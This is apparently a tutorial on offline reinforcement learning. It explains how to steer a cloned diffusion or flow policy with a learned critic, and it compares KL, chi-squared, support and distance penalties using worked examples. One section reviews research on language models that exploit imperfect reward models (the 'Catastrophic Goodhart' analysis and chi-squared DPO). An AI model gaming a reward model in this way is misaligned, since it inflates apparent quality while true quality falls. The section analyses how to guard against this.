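# Steering a behaviour-cloned policy toward high value in offline reinforcement learning

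## The data, the cloned policy and the learned value function

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions that earns as much reward as possible. The program usually learns online, by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it must learn how to act using only a fixed record of past behaviour, produced by people or by other programs. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give health care as an example in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Treatment histories already exist, but no clinician would let a half-trained program experiment on patients. The problem is milder in robotics, where collecting new experience on real machines is slow and expensive.

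In one approach, a generative model from the same family as image generators learns to imitate the recorded actions, and a separate network learns to predict how much reward an action will lead to. The network's output then steers the generative model toward actions with higher predicted reward. But strong steering pushes it toward actions that are rare or absent in the data, where the predictions are least reliable.

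### States, actions and values

A state s is what the program can observe at one moment, for instance the joint angles of a robot arm and the positions of the objects in front of it. An action a is what the program does next, usually a short list of numbers such as motor commands. The environment then produces a reward r and a new state s′. A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the total reward that follows, with later rewards counting for less:

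return = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …

The discount factor γ is a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

An offline dataset is a collection of transitions (s, a, r, s′). Whatever produced the actions is called the behaviour policy. It might be one skilled operator, five operators of mixed ability, a half-trained controller, or all of these together, but the formalism treats it as a single distribution over actions in each state. This distribution is unknown, and the dataset contains only samples from it.

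Two functions measure how good a policy is. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy itself would take in s. Their difference is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Suppose a policy picks between two actions with equal probability, and their Q values are 10 and 4. Then V is 7 and the advantages are +3 and −3. Increasing the first action's probability to three quarters raises the expected return in that state to 8.5, if later behaviour stays the same. Every method in this literature improves on the data by shifting probability toward actions with higher advantage in some way, and the next section defines the standard version, the tilted policy.

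Q also satisfies a recursion. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ·Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from the policy in s′

The critic is a neural network that learns Q from the data. It outputs a number for any state and action, and training moves Q(s, a) toward r + γ·Q(s′, a′) for each recorded transition. The dataset contains s, a, r and s′, but a′ comes from the policy and may be an action that nobody ever took. Most of the problems described below come from a′.

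### Cloning the behaviour policy

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a network to make the recorded action more probable in each recorded state, by minimising the average of −log π(a | s) over the dataset. It does not use the rewards. The resulting cloned policy performs only about as well as the behaviour in the dataset.

The clone can also perform much worse than the behaviour in the data. Levine and colleagues restate a known result for the case where every recorded action is optimal. If the clone errs with probability ε on states like those in the dataset, the best available bound on its expected number of mistakes over an episode of H steps grows as H²·ε. If the learner could instead visit the states its own policy reaches and obtain correct actions there, the bound would grow only as H·ε. Ignoring constants, an error rate of one in a thousand over a hundred steps gives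 a bound of 10 mistakes without these corrections and 0.1 with them. These figures are worst cases rather than predictions, but errors can compound because one mistake leads the clone to an unfamiliar state, where it has no training and makes further mistakes.

A second problem is the form of the distribution. For a long time the standard choice was a Gaussian, with a network outputting the mean and variance of each component of the action. Suppose a robot arm has to get round a post, and half the demonstrators go left and half go right. The best-fitting Gaussian has its mean in the middle, so its most probable action drives the arm into the post, which no demonstrator did.

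*Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hunt and Zhou, 2022) compares a Gaussian clone with a diffusion model on a toy dataset. The dataset contains 10,000 two-dimensional actions drawn from four tight clusters, centred 0.8 above, below, left and right of the origin, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best-fitting Gaussian peaks at the origin, sixteen cluster standard deviations from every cluster centre. The Gaussian clone put its highest density where there were no data, while the diffusion model recovered all four clusters. Wang, Hunt and Zhou then attached rewards to the clusters and trained policies to seek reward while staying close to the data. The Gaussian-based method never reached the best cluster, because the pull meant to keep it near the data drew it toward the empty centre. The toy example was designed by researchers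 proposing a diffusion method, but it still shows that a policy held close to a poor clone is not necessarily held close to the data.

### Flow matching and diffusion

Flow matching is one way to train a model that can represent several clusters at once. Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, set out the general theory, and the notation here follows Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, who apply it to policies. Each training step takes a recorded pair (s, a), draws a vector a_0 of Gaussian noise, draws a number t uniformly between 0 and 1, and mixes the two vectors:

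a_t = (1 − t)·a_0 + t·a

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise and at t = 1 it is the recorded action. (This t measures progress from noise to action. It has nothing to do with time in the episode.) The network v receives a_t, t and s, and predicts the direction from the noise to the action. Its loss is the squared error

‖ v(a_t, t, s) − (a − a_0) ‖²

To produce an action in a new state, the sampler starts from fresh noise and takes N steps. At each step, the network computes a velocity, and the sampler moves the current point by 1/N times that velocity. This is Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for following a velocity field.

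This works even though the network never learns which noise vector belongs to which action. The paths between many pairs (a_0, a) pass through the same point a_t, and a network trained on squared error predicts the average of their directions. Lipman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, following these averaged directions exactly still turns the noise distribution into the data distribution.

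A one-dimensional example shows the effect of this averaging. Suppose the recorded actions are −1 and +1 in equal proportion, and the network has learned the exact velocity. Starting from a noise value of 0.6, four Euler steps move the point to 0.45, 0.37, 0.49 and then 1.00. The point first moves toward zero, the average of the two actions, because both have similar weight when the noise is high. As the noise falls, the nearer action gets most of the weight and the point moves toward it. Starting from −0.6 produces the mirror-image path, which ends at −1.

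With a single Euler step, the same sampler outputs exactly zero whatever the starting noise, which is the same error as the Gaussian's. *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) explains that each noise–action pair defines a straight line, but the network averages over conflicting lines, so the sampled paths curve. Following a curve takes several steps, each of which requires one network evaluation.

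Diffusion models are older than flow models and related to them. They learn to undo a gradual corruption of the data by noise, usually by training a network to predict the noise mixed into a corrupted sample. Predicting the noise is equivalent to learning the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy actions, which points toward regions where noisy actions are more common. The usual diffusion sampler also adds a little fresh noise at each step, whereas the flow sampler is deterministic given its starting point.

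For the linear mixture above, score and velocity carry the same information. Solving the mixing equation for a gives a − a_0 = (a_t − a_0)/t. The average noise at a given a_t equals −(1 − t) times the score. Substituting one into the other gives, for t strictly between 0 and 1,

velocity = ( a_t + (1 − t)·score ) / t

One can therefore steer a flow by computing a correction to the score and converting it to a correction to the velocity. The conversion multiplies the correction by (1 − t)/t, which is large near the noise end and falls to zero at the action end. A steering strength given for scores must therefore be rescaled before it is used for velocities.

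### Why not simply maximise the critic?

A policy that outputs the action with the highest Q in each state tends to fail badly offline, because the critic assigns unrealistic values to state–action pairs that the dataset does not contain. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

They trace it to three related causes. The most obvious is missing data. The network returns a number for any action, but the training loss doesn't constrain that number when the dataset has no similar actions. The second is that when outcomes are random, a finite sample of transitions misrepresents what the environment does. The third is that, even with enough data, the loss weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the dataset, so the fit can be poor on the pairs a new policy would visit most.

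These errors matter more because maximising over actions prevents them from averaging out. Suppose ten actions have the same true value and the critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates will exceed the true value by about 1.5 on average. With a hundred actions the excess is about 2.5, and the chosen action is still no better than a random one. A continuous action space has infinitely many candidates, and the largest errors tend to lie far from the data. The recursion compounds the overestimation, because an inflated Q(s′, a′) becomes part of the training target for the preceding state.

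Online learning can correct this error. If the critic overrates an action, the policy tries it and gets less reward than predicted, and the new data pull the estimate down. Fujimoto and colleagues even allow that such errors can be useful online, as a crude incentive to explore. Offline, the policy can't try the action, so the overestimate stays. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) still gives this as the reason for keeping a policy near its data.

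The original experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains a critic together with a policy that maximises the critic's value estimate. An offline DDPG agent learned, without interacting with the environment, from each of three datasets: the full, deliberately noisy history of another agent's training; the data that another DDPG agent was collecting at the same time for its own learning; and a million transitions from an expert. In all three settings, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged.

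The second dataset is the most informative because both agents ran the same algorithm on identical data, so poor data cannot explain the large gap that appeared in every trial. The agents differed in that only one's mistakes fed back into the data. On the expert data, the offline agent soon abandoned the expert's actions for others whose value its critic overestimated. A follow-up on Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), found that existing algorithms again performed worse than the behaviour policy, so the problem does not depend on continuous actions.

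Levine and colleagues point out that offline reinforcement learning has to answer "what if" questions, because a policy that beats the recorded behaviour must at some point do something different from it. The policy can still stay close to the data, however. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, when the states and actions are finite in number and the environment is deterministic, Q-learning restricted to actions found in the dataset will match or outperform the behaviour policy from any state in the dataset. Such a learner gains by choosing well among recorded actions and by joining good stretches of different episodes. The theorem does not cover neural networks or continuous actions, but their practical algorithm uses the same idea, in which a generative model proposes actions that resemble the data, a second network perturbs them slightly, and the critic picks the best. Much of the later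 work on steering seems to descend from that design.

### From a critic to a policy

Policy extraction is the step that turns a dataset and a critic into a policy. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write this step as a separate function from the one that learns the critic from data. They argue that the habit of training the two together comes from online learning, where a better policy collects better data for the critic. That benefit disappears when the dataset is fixed.

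In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested how much policy extraction matters. Across eight environments, they combined several value-learning methods with three extraction methods and varied the amount of data given to each stage. The choice of extraction method often affected performance more than the choice of value-learning method, even though a perfect critic would already determine the best action. They also found that much of the remaining shortfall in performance came from states the policy reached only when it ran. This is a form of the cloning problem described earlier, and a better critic alone would not fix it.

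Four collections of simulated tasks recur in this literature. D4RL, the oldest, covers walking and running robots, an ant-like robot in a maze, a dexterous hand and a kitchen. Park and colleagues regard its locomotion tasks as relatively simple and saturated. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) introduced 85 datasets over eight types of environment. Its tasks originally required a policy to reach whatever goal it was given, but studies such as *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) use variants that fix one goal and reward progress toward it. Robomimic supplies robot-arm tasks with demonstrations, many recorded from human operators. LIBERO has 130 robot-arm tasks specified by written instructions.

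In all of them, the practitioner has trained a cloned policy and a critic, and both are imperfect. Running the clone unchanged ignores whatever the critic has learned about reward, but choosing actions only to maximise the critic's estimate risks the failure that Fujimoto and colleagues saw on Hopper. The practitioner must therefore decide how far to move from the data, and how to do it.

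## Choosing the target: the data policy reweighted by value

To improve on the data, a policy has to depart from it, and the usual way to limit the departure is to put a price on it. Write μ(a | s) for the behaviour policy. In a single state s, the standard objective for a new policy π is

average of Q(s, a) under π − β·KL(π ‖ μ)

where the KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ μ) = average of log[ π(a | s) / μ(a | s) ], with a drawn from π

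The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π concentrates on actions that μ rarely takes. If π always takes an action that μ takes with probability 1/100, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The objective subtracts β units of reward for each nat of divergence, where β is the temperature.

### The policy that maximises the objective

The best policy follows from a few lines of algebra. Define

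π*(a | s) = μ(a | s)·exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the average of exp(Q(s, a)/β) under μ, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Q(s, a) = β·log[ π*(a | s) / μ(a | s) ] + β·log Z(s)

Substitute this for Q in the objective, and μ cancels:

objective = β·log Z(s) − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the unique maximiser. This is the standard form of the tilted policy. The objective's maximum is β·log Z(s), provided Z(s) is finite.

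For the two equally likely actions from the previous section, with Q values of 10 and 4, the tilted policy picks the better one 52.5% of the time at β = 60, 73% at β = 6 and 95% at β = 2. Because β has the units of reward, multiplying every reward by ten while keeping β fixed makes the tilt ten times as strong. A temperature that suits one task is therefore a poor guide to the right temperature for a task with a different reward scale. Replacing Q with the advantage doesn't change the policy, since V(s) is the same for every action and cancels when dividing by Z(s).

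The tilted policy approaches μ as β grows and, as β falls to zero, concentrates on the highest-valued action among those that μ can take. At any temperature, it gives no probability to actions that μ never takes. But in practice the cloned policy replaces μ, and a clone usually gives a little probability to actions that nobody took.

*FLOWRL* (Gao, Chen et al., 2026), a survey and code library for reinforcement learning with diffusion policies, derives the same formula and uses it to classify methods by the policy that replaces μ. A uniform distribution gives online methods that encourage exploration, the previous version of the policy gives methods that update in cautious steps, and the behaviour policy gives offline methods.

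Zhou and colleagues write the offline objective over whole episodes, with a KL cost in every state the new policy visits. The optimal policy keeps its exponential form, but its Q must be the value of continuing with the new policy, minus future KL costs. If the critic estimates the behaviour policy's Q instead, the formula gives one step of improvement over the behaviour policy rather than the solution to the full problem.

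### Reweighting by the true advantage cannot lower the return

The exponential has no monopoly on improvement. Frans and colleagues consider any policy of the form

π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s)·f(A(s, a))

where A is the behaviour policy's true advantage and f is bounded, never negative and never decreasing. They prove that the expected return of π is at least that of μ. The exponential qualifies when returns are bounded, and so does a threshold that keeps every action with A ≥ 0 and discards the rest.

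The first of the proof's two parts concerns a single state. Dividing f(A) by its average under μ gives a weight W whose average is 1, and the average advantage under the new policy is the average of W·A under μ. This equals the covariance of W and A, because the advantage averages zero under μ by definition. For two actions drawn independently from μ, the product of the difference in their weights and the difference in their advantages is never negative, because the action with the higher advantage never has the lower weight. The average of this product is twice the covariance, so the covariance cannot be negative.

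The other part extends the result to an episode. The advantage at step t is the expected value of r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). Add these up along an episode generated by π, discounting each by γ^t, and every V except the first cancels against its neighbour. What remains is the performance difference lemma:

return of π − return of μ = average, over episodes run by π, of A(s_0, a_0) + γ·A(s_1, a_1) + γ²·A(s_2, a_2) + …

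The advantages are those of the behaviour policy, evaluated in the states the new policy reaches. Many proofs of policy improvement require the two policies to stay close because they bound the advantage only on the behaviour policy's states. Here the average advantage is non-negative in every state, so the proof holds whichever states the new policy reaches.

The theorem compares a tilted policy with the data, not with other tilted policies, so a stronger tilt can do worse than a weaker one. In a constructed two-step task without discounting, going left at the start ends the episode with a reward of 1. Going right leads to a second state, where the behaviour policy gets a reward of 10 only 5% of the time and otherwise gets nothing. If the behaviour policy goes left and right equally often, its return is 0.75. Tilting it by its exact Q function gives a return of about 4.4 at β = 1, but only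 about 1.06 with the stronger tilt at β = 0.1. Going right has a Q of only 0.5 because Q is calculated for the behaviour policy's actions in the second state. The stronger tilt therefore almost never goes right, although the tilted policy would collect the 10 nearly every time it got there.

### The same reweighting with a learned advantage

A practitioner has only the critic's estimate, so the weight is f(Â) and not f(A). The covariance argument still shows that the *estimated* advantage rises. The true improvement in a state is the covariance of f(Â) with A, and nothing in the proof prevents that from being negative. Frans and colleagues list this among their limitations, since their theory assumes true advantages and exact sampling from the reweighted policy. (The sampling assumption fails too, for reasons that belong with the guidance methods.)

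For the exponential tilt, one can say exactly when a little more steering helps. Differentiating the average true value with respect to 1/β gives

rate of change of true value = covariance of the critic's Q and the true Q, with actions drawn from the current tilted policy

Steering starts from μ, so a gentle tilt helps whenever the critic is positively correlated with the true value on the data. As the tilt strengthens, whether further steering helps depends on the correlation among the actions the steered policy now takes, which can be negative even when the correlation on the data is high.

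A one-state example makes this concrete. It is constructed and worked by hand, and its numbers come from no published experiment. Let the behaviour policy be a standard normal distribution over a one-dimensional action a, and let the true value be

Q(a) = a − a²/4

The best action is a = 2, with a value of 1. Suppose the critic can only represent straight lines. Under a standard normal, a and a² are uncorrelated and the average of a² is 1, so the least-squares fit with unlimited data is

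critic's value = a − 1/4

This critic is good by ordinary standards. It explains 89% of the variance of the true Q over the data, and its mean squared error is 1/8. Its error is (a² − 1)/4, so it slightly underestimates Q for actions between −1 and 1 and overestimates it more and more as actions move further outside that range.

Multiplying the normal density by exp(a/β) and completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same variance and mean m = 1/β. Its KL divergence from μ is m²/2. The average of a² under the new distribution is m² + 1, so the predicted value is m − 1/4 and the true value is m − m²/4 − 1/4.

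| m = 1/β | KL (nats) | Predicted value | True value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.75 | −0.25 | 4 |

The predicted value rises by 1 in every row. The true value peaks at m = 2, and by m = 4 the policy is no better than the unsteered clone. Beyond that, the true value keeps falling without limit. The covariance formula gives the same peak, because the covariance of the critic and the true Q under the tilted policy is 1 − m/2, which changes sign at m = 2.

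The data also covers the steered policy's actions less well further down the table. At m = 2, half of the policy's actions exceed 2, compared with 2.3% of the data. At m = 4, half of them exceed 4, and a dataset of 10,000 actions contains on average 0.3 such actions. Strong tilting would do no harm if the true Q replaced the critic. At β = 0.25, the row where the learned critic has lost all its gains, tilting with the true Q gives an average value of 0.81, which moves toward 1 at smaller temperatures.

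The gap in this example is exactly half the KL divergence, so a KL penalty with β = 0.5 cancels the critic's overestimation along this family of policies. This temperature also gives the highest true value. The KL penalty can therefore work well with the right coefficient, but the predicted values can't be used to identify that coefficient. The exact match also depends on the error and the divergence both being quadratic in m.

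### What each divergence guarantees about the gap

The gap between predicted and true value is the critic's error, e = critic's Q − true Q, averaged under the steered policy. An ideal penalty would bound this gap from above using what we might know about the critic on the data.

The first derivation already supplies a ceiling based on KL. Put e in place of Q, and the statement that the objective never exceeds β·log Z(s) becomes, for any positive number c,

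gap ≤ c·KL(π ‖ μ) + c·log( average of exp(e/c) under μ )

The chi-squared divergence supplies a different one. It is the average under μ of (π/μ − 1)², so 1 + χ² is the average of the squared ratio (π/μ)². The gap equals the average under μ of (π/μ)·e, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

gap ≤ √( (1 + χ²)·mean squared error of the critic on the data )

For the normal distributions above, 1 + χ² = exp(m²). The actual gap is 0.25 at m = 1, 1 at m = 2 and 4 at m = 4. With the mean squared error of 1/8, the chi-squared ceiling at these values of m is 0.58, 2.6 and over 1,000. The KL ceiling, using the best c for each m, is 0.54, 1.48 and 4.75.

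KL does much better in that comparison, but it requires much stronger information about the critic's errors. The average of exp(e/c) depends on the largest errors, however rare they are. The chi-squared ceiling requires only the mean squared error, and it holds wherever the errors lie. Even the mean squared error is hard to obtain in offline reinforcement learning. The critic's training loss measures its distance from r + γ·Q(s′, a′), which itself contains an estimate, so a low loss does not establish a low error against the true Q.

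The two divergences therefore protect against different things. KL suffices when large errors are exponentially rare and β is well chosen. Two theoretical papers from 2024 examine what happens when those conditions fail. Both concern language models trained on human preferences, where a learned reward model serves as the critic and a whole response counts as one action.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike normal distributions. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under μ, Z(s) is infinite at every temperature, so the KL-penalised objective has no maximum and no tilted policy exists.

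Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward distribution, there are policies with arbitrarily high predicted reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from μ. They construct such a policy by picking a high threshold t and raising the probability of rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c, leaving everything else in proportion. This raises the average reward by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability rose. Under heavy tails that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

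Suppose the learned reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so that only one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises the average predicted reward by 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A second policy that produces responses scoring above a million once in 100,000 times achieves the same gain with a KL of only 0.0003 nats. If the rewards followed a standard normal distribution instead, a gain of 15 would require a KL of at least 112.5 nats. The second policy has a lower KL than the first but a higher chi-squared divergence, about 100 million compared with 100,000, so a chi-squared penalty would rule out both.

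If the true quality of responses is light-tailed, a policy this close to μ in KL can't have a true value much above μ's. All of the predicted gain is then error, which is the "catastrophic" case in the paper's title.

How often this would happen in practice is much less clear. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of token sequences with two open reward models. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, although those for one set of random sequences were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats but gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is very little for so much divergence. They also note that policies that exploit the reward model are only one family of high-scoring policies, so training may never find them, and that a bounded reward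 function prevents the problem.

Offline reinforcement learning can often use that last remedy. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no return exceeds 100, so one can clip the critic's output at 100. This bounds the errors and makes their tails formally light, but an error of 90 on a useless action is still possible.

Light tails do not guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues prove that average true quality grows without limit as β goes to zero if the error is light-tailed and *independent* of true quality, and true quality is light-tailed but has no upper limit. Their counterexample drops only the independence assumption. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 get an error with a standard deviation of 2, and the others get none. Selecting for ever higher scores then drives average true quality to zero, because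 an extreme score is much more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from an excellent one. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, and they think this kind of dependence explains why other researchers have still seen quality fall under optimisation.

Independence is implausible for a critic trained offline, because its error depends on the action and tends to be largest where data are scarce. In the one-state example, the true value falls without limit even though the error is light-tailed.

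### Rare actions and bounded rewards

Even with bounded rewards, a steered policy can greatly magnify errors on rare actions, as Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. The ratio π/μ controls how much it magnifies them. With rewards between 0 and R, an exponential tilt can multiply an action's probability by as much as exp(R/β), while the policy they propose can multiply it by at most 1 + R/β, up to constant factors. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are roughly 22,000 and 11.

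The smaller factor comes from replacing the KL penalty with chi-squared. With a penalty of (β/2)·χ², setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

π(a | s) = μ(a | s)·max( 0, 1 + (Q(s, a) − ν(s))/β )

where ν(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight grows in a straight line instead of exponentially, and poor actions drop out altogether. It never decreases with the value and is never negative, so the improvement theorem covers this policy as well. The factor of one half makes the two penalties agree for small departures from μ, so comparing them at the same β is reasonable.

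Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four actions and a dataset of n comparisons. The behaviour policy takes a safe action, worth 1/2, half the time. Two rare actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have probability 1/(2n). A fourth action, worth 0, has the remaining probability. There is a fair chance that neither rare action appears in the data. The reward model then cannot distinguish them and may assign the value 1 to the wrong one.

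When the policies are computed from their definitions with n = 1,000, the exponential tilt fails abruptly as β falls. The behaviour policy is worth 0.25, and always taking the safe action would give 0.5. The KL-tilted policy is worth 0.46 at β = 0.2, but only 0.25 at β = 0.072, the same as the behaviour policy. At β = 0.05 it is worth 0.02, because it takes the worthless rare action about 96% of the time. The chi-squared policy is worth 0.50 to two decimal places at all three temperatures, though it drops to 0.37 by β = 0.001.

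In this example, KL regularisation works with a well-chosen β. Huang and colleagues prove that the exponential tilt fails here at every β below 1/(2·log n), however large the dataset. They then give a more elaborate construction in which it fails at every β, so no setting avoids both overconfidence in the reward model and excessive caution.

The chi-squared ceiling explains why the straight-line tilt is safer. If C = 1 + χ² and ε² is the mean squared error on the data, the predicted value exceeds the true value by at most ε·√C. Subtracting a penalty of (β/2)·C from the prediction lowers this bound to ε·√C − (β/2)·C, which is never more than ε²/(2β), however far the policy is from the data. In the four-action example at β = 0.05, that margin is 0.01. The earlier formula gives a margin of 0.62 for a KL penalty, which is larger than the value of the safe action.

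Huang and colleagues turn this argument into a guarantee. Up to constants, their policy falls short of any competing policy by no more than

ε·√C + β·C + ε²/β

where C now belongs to the competitor. The middle term is the cost of caution and the last is the cost of trusting the reward model too much. They balance when β is proportional to ε/√C, so a more accurate critic justifies a stronger tilt. The bound compares the learned policy with every policy that the data cover well, and poor coverage elsewhere does not weaken it. It assumes that the class of policies being searched contains the optimal one. It also leaves open how to choose β from data, since the ideal setting depends on quantities that nobody observes. The analysis covers a single decision per prompt, and Huang and colleagues leave its extension to multi-step problems for future work.

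They also compared Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) with their own version of it in a small experiment on summarising online posts. DPO is a standard method that trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and implicitly uses a KL penalty. Their version adds a chi-squared term. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries, and GPT-4o judged them against a baseline. At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, DPO won 55.8% of comparisons and the chi-squared version won 56.5%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, DPO won 38.0% and the chi-squared version 48.0%. With β reduced to 0.005, DPO won 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while the chi-squared version stayed between 50% and 53%.

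These results come from one small model and one task, and Huang and colleagues call them preliminary. They support the claim that the chi-squared version tolerates a badly chosen β much better, but give little reason to expect a higher peak from it.

The one-state example behaves similarly. At β = 0.25, the KL-tilted policy has an average action of 4 and a true value of −0.25. With the same β and straight-line critic, the chi-squared policy has an average action of 1.46 and a true value of 0.83. Reducing β more than 600-fold, to 0.0004, moves the chi-squared policy's average action only to about 3.5, where the true value is still 0.39.

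### Penalising states as well as actions

All of these divergences compare actions within a state, but a policy that departs slightly from the data policy in every state can end up in states quite unlike those in the data. KL divergences add up along an episode. Shifting each action by a tenth of a standard deviation adds 0.005 nats per step, or 5 nats over a thousand steps.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares penalties on a policy's action distribution with penalties on its occupancy measure, which is the frequency with which it visits each state and takes each action there. In five environments where a policy can score well on an imperfect reward while doing badly on the true one, penalising occupancy consistently gave better results, and chi-squared penalties often outperformed KL. The paper attributes the second result to how the penalties grow when a policy visits a state–action pair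 more often than the original policy did. The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies, while the chi-squared penalty grows in proportion to the ratio itself.

An occupancy penalty is harder to apply when steering a fixed clone offline, because it depends on which states the steered policy will reach. Finding that out requires either running the policy or trusting a model of the environment. Most methods therefore work state by state and do not penalise changes in which states the policy visits.

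### Support constraints and distances between actions

Both KL and chi-squared measure how rare an action is relative to the others in the same state, which is sometimes the wrong quantity. Suppose 1% of a million transitions come from an expert and the rest from beginners. Copying only the expert gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 99, even though 10,000 expert transitions might be enough to train an accurate critic. A support constraint handles this better because it permits any action that the behaviour policy takes with more than some minimum probability, and adds no penalty for favouring one permitted action over another.

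The minimum is hard to set. A normal distribution gives some probability density to every action, so the literal support in the one-state example excludes nothing. If actions between −2 and 2 are allowed, which covers 95% of the data, the straight-line critic is highest at a = 2, and the policy that chooses it happens to be optimal. Extending the limit to 3 gives a true value of 0.75, and extending it to 4 gives zero. There is no further protection within the limits, because the policy goes to the edge, where the critic has the least data. The algorithm of Fujimoto and colleagues, described earlier, is close to this idea.

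A fourth option ignores probabilities and penalises the distance between the policy's action and recorded ones, usually the squared difference. This is appealing for motor commands because an action that differs from a recorded one by a thousandth of a unit is physically almost the same, even though a policy that always takes it has an infinite KL divergence from a continuous behaviour policy. If neither the critic nor the true Q changes by more than L per unit of distance, staying close to recorded actions also limits how much the critic's error can grow, since moving a distance d from a recorded action adds at most 2·L·d to it.

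But average distance is misleading when the data have several clusters. In the earlier example of a robot arm that must pass a post, equal numbers of demonstrators chose −1 and +1. The average squared distance to a demonstrated action is 1 from the middle, where the post is, and 2 from +1. The penalty therefore favours driving into the post. Measuring the distance from one action drawn from the clone avoids this, because a small move from +1 stays near +1.

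On these arguments, KL is not the safest penalty, but most methods for steering diffusion and flow models still target the exponential tilt, partly for computational reasons. The logarithm of the tilted policy is log μ(a | s) + Q(s, a)/β plus a constant, so its gradient with respect to the action is the clone's score plus 1/β times the critic's gradient, and Z(s) disappears. With the chi-squared policy, the gradient of the log weight is the critic's gradient divided by β + Q(s, a) − ν(s). A sampler would therefore need ν(s) for every state, and finding it requires averaging over the behaviour policy's actions each time.

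## Training the cloned policy and the critic

The cloned policy and the critic learn from the same dataset, but they can be trained separately and in either order, because cloning doesn't use the rewards and several ways of training a critic don't use the policy. Order matters when the critic is also used to train the policy. Chen and Fleming (2025), in *Modular Diffusion Policy Training*, found that a diffusion policy learned faster when the critic had finished training first and stayed frozen. With a half-trained critic, the policy's early progress was slower than with no critic at all. They used only three seeds per method on D4RL tasks. A half-trained critic can't slow down a pure clone, which is trained without the critic.

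### The cloned policy

The examples of the four clusters and the post already give reasons to prefer a flow or diffusion model to a Gaussian. Model size also matters. On five tasks with three cubes, Zhou and colleagues enlarged both the clone and the critic from 0.8 to 3.2 million parameters, and their steered policy's performance rose almost fourfold. At 12.7 million parameters it overfitted. Because they enlarged the two networks together, we can't tell which had been too small.

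Much recent work also changes what counts as an action. An action chunk is a short sequence of actions that the policy produces at once and then executes one by one, without using any new observation. Zhou and colleagues use chunks of five, so a motor command of five numbers becomes a vector of 25. The critic scores whole chunks, and its training target becomes

r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + … + γ⁴·r_{t+4} + γ⁵·(estimated value of s_{t+5})

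A reward 100 steps away now reaches the present through 20 estimates instead of 100, which leaves fewer places for errors to enter.

In exchange, the policy can't react for five steps, and the critic can overestimate the value of chunks in a way that more data won't fix. Suppose one of two doors opens at random just after a chunk begins, and the recorded operator always walks through the open one. Every recorded chunk succeeds, whether it goes left or right, so the critic gives both a value of 1. But a policy that commits to a chunk before the door opens will succeed only half the time.

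Some practitioners can also choose what data to collect. Park and colleagues compared datasets from expert policies with different amounts of random noise added to the actions, on an ant-like robot in a maze and on a robot hand handling a pen. Noisier experts make more mistakes but visit more states. Performance generally improved with wider coverage despite the worse actions, and they recommend favouring coverage over quality, particularly around the states a good policy would visit. This advice depends on a later stage removing the noise, so cleaner data would be better for a clone that will run without steering.

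### Learning the behaviour policy's values

The simplest way to train a critic without evaluating unfamiliar actions is to let a′ be the action that came next in the dataset. The target for Q(s, a) is still r + γ·Q(s′, a′). This method is called SARSA, after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. It estimates the behaviour policy's Q function, which the improvement theorem in the previous section requires.

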